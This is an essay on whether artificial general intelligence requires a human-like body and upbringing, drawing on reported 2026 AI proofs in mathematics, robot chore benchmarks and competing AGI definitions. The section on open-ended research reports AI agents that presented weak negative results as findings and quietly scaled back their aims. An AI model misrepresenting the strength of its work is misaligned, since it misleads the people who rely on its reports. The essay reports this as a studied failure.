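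An aeroplane matches a bird at sustained flight and easily beats it on speed and load, but it cannot land on a twig, find its own food or raise young. It would therefore fail a test of general ability based on everything birds do. Similarly, a machine may surpass people at some kinds of thinking but lack others, and so fall short of a human standard of general intelligence.

The mathematician Eugenia Cheng has used a helicopter to make the opposite point, that the method matters. According to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compared that proof to a helicopter reaching the top of Everest, which would be a triumph for helicopters but would have nothing to do with mountaineering. That is a fair objection if mathematics is valuable mainly for the understanding people gain by doing it. It applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI) only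 if AGI also means doing something in the human way, and most recent definitions require only that the machine achieve the result.

### What machines had done by late 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is, roughly, whether they can "blow up", or predict an infinite speed at some point. In September 2026 OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on it. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, a hundred of them started with the Euler equations, a simpler version for fluids without internal friction, and found a blowup after about 50 hours. After 88 hours the agents had a proof that the full equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, confirmed the proof.

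These systems do not solve problems the way a person does. If all the agents ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, equivalent to one person working nonstop for a century. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, perhaps 100 billion words, which is roughly 700 times as many as a child hears by the age of ten.

On 6 October, OpenAI announced solutions to 372 more long-standing problems. It had given its agents 4,000, so they succeeded on about 9%, and it released no data on the failures, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying a great many cases, whereas a general proof needs an argument that covers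 every case. The average result took about as much computation as three hours' use of OpenAI's best public service, so most did not need a vast team of agents.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

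Nobody built these systems by scanning a brain, and none of them developed as a child does. They are therefore strong evidence that sustained and original abstract reasoning does not require the brain's route, but weaker evidence about general intelligence. Mathematics is the clearest example of what Fjelland called an idealised world, one that exact rules describe completely, and he never claimed that computers would do badly there.

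### Text as inherited experience

Defenders of the environment premise can reply that these systems still depend on the human environment, because people with bodies, teachers and colleagues worked out nearly everything the models learned from. On this view, a language model learns the results of human upbringing indirectly, and its success shows how useful those results are.

The mathematical record supports much of this. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, developed the strategy behind the Navier–Stokes solution. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI and a rival team, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, relied heavily on their work. OpenAI may also have drawn on more recent work, since Buckmaster had been putting drafts into the company's coding tool. According to Live Science, OpenAI denied in a statement on X that its staff or agents had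 seen the work before its public release, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from such use had helped improve its models.

An example from October shows in detail what the inheritance can look like. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from the study of dynamical systems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding the trick, along with two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions deeply creative. The models had found new places to use a tool that humans invented.

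This is good evidence for the environment premise, but it is not enough to support the argument against AGI. A machine can satisfy the necessity premise by reproducing either the interaction that forms a mind or the product of that interaction. If "product" means a brain, language models are a counterexample for every ability they have, because they were not given a brain. If "product" also covers what people have written, language models satisfy the premise, so it is no longer an obstacle. Copying a library takes only a few hours, compared with the decades needed to raise a child. To keep the strong conclusion, a critic has to name something that general intelligence requires and that no record of human life contains.

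Individual humans, like machines, depend on other people's ideas. Sauer's trick built on earlier work, and no child raised without books or teachers would reinvent number theory. The contrast is clearer between machines and humanity as a whole, which worked out mathematics with no older civilisation to copy from. No group of machines has built up anything comparable from nothing. Whether machines could now carry on without further human contributions is a separate question that depends on what they can learn from sources other than text.

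### Getting beyond the text

Reinforcement learning can take a system past its training data when a computer can test the results. Suppose that a model writes a correct proof of some theorem only once in 10,000 attempts. A proof checker can pick that one out. To have a 99% chance of at least one success, the model needs

ln 100 / 0.0001 ≈ 46,000 attempts,

which is affordable for a short proof. Training on the success then makes similar proofs more likely, so the model can go on to theorems that were out of reach before. Nobody has to have written any of these proofs down.

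Training on human text gives a model a starting point from which success is rare but possible. By the same arithmetic, a program that typed at random from 30 symbols would need about 30^50, or 10^74, attempts to produce one particular proof of 50 symbols, so it would never succeed and would have nothing to learn from.

Some problems can be learned without human examples. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It could start from random play because every game of Go has a winner, so even very weak players get useful feedback, which most intellectual work doesn't give beginners.

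The Riemann proof suggests how far a system can move from its starting point. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes steering Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. The argument also derives from an older proof of a related result. But near the end, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced me". At one point, for a sum of length X, Claude suggested chaining together √X copies of an operation called a theta lift, or a thousand copies for a sum of a million terms. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

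Outsiders can seldom tell how much of such a result comes from reading and how much from trial and error. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published prompts, and summaries of what the model tried, for only ten of its October solutions. Still, the results rule out the simplest version of the dependence claim, that a model can only return what people have put into it. Where a reliable test exists, a model starts from human text, but there is no sign that the text limits how far it can go. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the methods should extend to anything "you can definitely test". That category is large but excludes much of what people do.

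### Robots

A missing body seems most likely to matter in physical work. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University ran a contest, the BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which a simulated robot had to complete 50 household chores. They gave entrants 10,000 recordings, 200 per chore, of people doing the chores by operating the same robot remotely. The winning program scored 26%, including credit for partly finished chores. Robots have probably improved since then.

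Chores punish small weaknesses because they have many steps. If a chore takes 30 steps and a robot performs each correctly 95% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in

0.95^30 ≈ 21%

of attempts. At 99.5% per step, it would finish 86% of the time. A robot can therefore look helpless when it is fairly good at every part of the job, and it could improve suddenly.

In the recordings, people completed the chores with the same simulated robot, so its body was good enough and the program lacked the skill to use it. Poor hands and a lack of touch add to the difficulty on real robots. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist who contributed to the January report by Fellous and colleagues, asks how a language model could ever grasp the meaning of "grasp" if it has never grasped anything. His point is doubtful for language, because controlled experiments have given little sign that a body improves a model's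 performance on text. But it is surely right for robots, since reading about eggs does not teach anyone how hard to squeeze one.

So bodily experience, meaning practice at moving things, is the most likely missing ingredient here. Robots don't need anything like a childhood to get it. Thousands of them can practise at once, in simulation or in warehouses, and engineers can copy what one learns to all the others.

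### Learning from a few examples

People often work out a rule from two or three examples, and AI systems have been bad at this. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed a set of puzzles to measure this ability. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, solved about 5% of them. In December 2024 the company's o3 model reached 87.5%, although it used an enormous amount of computation and had trained on sample puzzles.

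Neither model had a body. The main difference was that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering. A lack of bodily experience is therefore a poor explanation for the earlier failure, at least on puzzles of this kind. People still need far less computation and far fewer examples than AI models for many tasks, but what they inherit from evolution may explain that just as well as their upbringing does.

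A model also tends to lose what it works out from a few examples when the conversation ends. Henry Molaison, an American who lost most of his hippocampus in an operation in 1953, had a similar difficulty. The loss left him almost unable to form new lasting memories of facts or events, although he had a body and an ordinary childhood behind him and could still hold a conversation. The gap in AI looks like a fault in the design of its memory, which more experience of the world would not fix unless the system could keep what it learned.

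### Work that nobody can check quickly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan ran with others (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The team gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, allowing six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

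The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections. They understood the questions and proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with a different model went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

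Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading. The models were also older than the best available by the end of the year. One experiment cannot show that the gap is growing, since that would require measurements at two times. But the pattern of failure is specific enough to justify asking what caused it.

The lack of a body probably doesn't explain why machines do brilliantly at mathematics research and badly at AI research. Both consist mostly of reading, thinking and typing, so a body should matter about equally in each. The difference is that mathematical proofs can be checked automatically. A proof checker can detect a failed attempt within seconds, and a developer can run millions of such checks during training. Nobody has a program that can determine whether a research question was worth asking, or whether it was time to start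 again.

One of the failures does have a plausible link with lived experience. The agents seemed to have little sense of what six days meant, even though they could look up how much time and money they had left. People get a feel for time by living through it and missing deadlines. Researchers also develop judgement over years of apprenticeship, in which supervisors criticise their plans and colleagues ignore their dull results. This supports the part of the environment premise that concerns other people. A machine could perhaps learn something similar from long projects with human feedback, though that feedback would be slow and expensive to collect.

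Mathematics also includes open-ended work, such as choosing fruitful problems, and success at this is harder to check than a solution. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that using open problems as tests for AI could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Hindustan Times reports that more than 8,000 of their colleagues have added their names.

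### Whether AGI already exists

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what AGI means. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as a machine that matches a well-educated adult in ten areas, taken from a long-established theory of human mental abilities. Each area is worth ten points, and a system must score all 100 to count as an AGI.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
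| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 was not an AGI by this measure, and much better models have appeared since. Of the 43 points it lacked, 22 were in the three kinds of memory. The definition leaves out physical skill, so a machine could score 100 without being able to pick up a cup.

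Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving each area the same weight. A system that scores 90% on speed earns nine points even if it cannot remember anything from one day to the next, and Reynolds doubts that such a system could count as generally intelligent. The objection is sound for partial scores, since a system with no lasting memory could still reach 90, but it doesn't affect the final verdict, which requires full marks in every area. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits definitions of this type with fixing their list of abilities in advance, so that nobody can drop inconvenient abilities after seeing a system's results. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a system may wait for a prompt or must act on its own initiative.

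In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. They pointed out that no person is good at everything, and that people who make mistakes and forget things still count as generally intelligent. They saw no reason to hold machines to a stricter standard or to require them to work as people do. They answered the objection that language models have no bodies with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who for years communicated almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser.

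Hawking is a weaker example than he seems, because he grew up with a healthy body and fell ill only as a young man. His life shows that someone can use general intelligence with very little movement, but not that they could acquire it that way. The children with muscular atrophy are better evidence on that point. Critics of the comment, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, replied that producing the answers an intelligent person would give is only a statistical approximation of intelligence, and that it can fail when a problem differs from the training data. The results in mathematics have since weakened this reply, because they include proofs of problems that nobody had solved before. The rejected research papers show that the reply still has some merit.

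Marcus also helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires AGI to have lasting memory. Chen's group holds that a system can lack lasting memory and still be generally intelligent, so the two sides could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

In the January report by Fellous and colleagues, Christopher Kanan proposes retiring the term and treating economically useful systems and human-like minds as separate goals, which would avoid this kind of dispute. He compares the useful systems now within reach to the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, which can answer almost any question and operate other equipment but has no goals of its own. He expects their creativity to be limited to combining old ideas in new ways. Sauer's trick fits that description and helped settle two open problems, so the limit may be less restrictive than it sounds.

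The ship's computer already appears not to need the brain's route to general intelligence, although physical jobs remain a large exception. For a human-like mind, Kanan requires lifelong learning, internal simulation and some form of body, which would make part of that route necessary. These requirements are far fewer than what a human childhood involves, and they do not include copying a brain.
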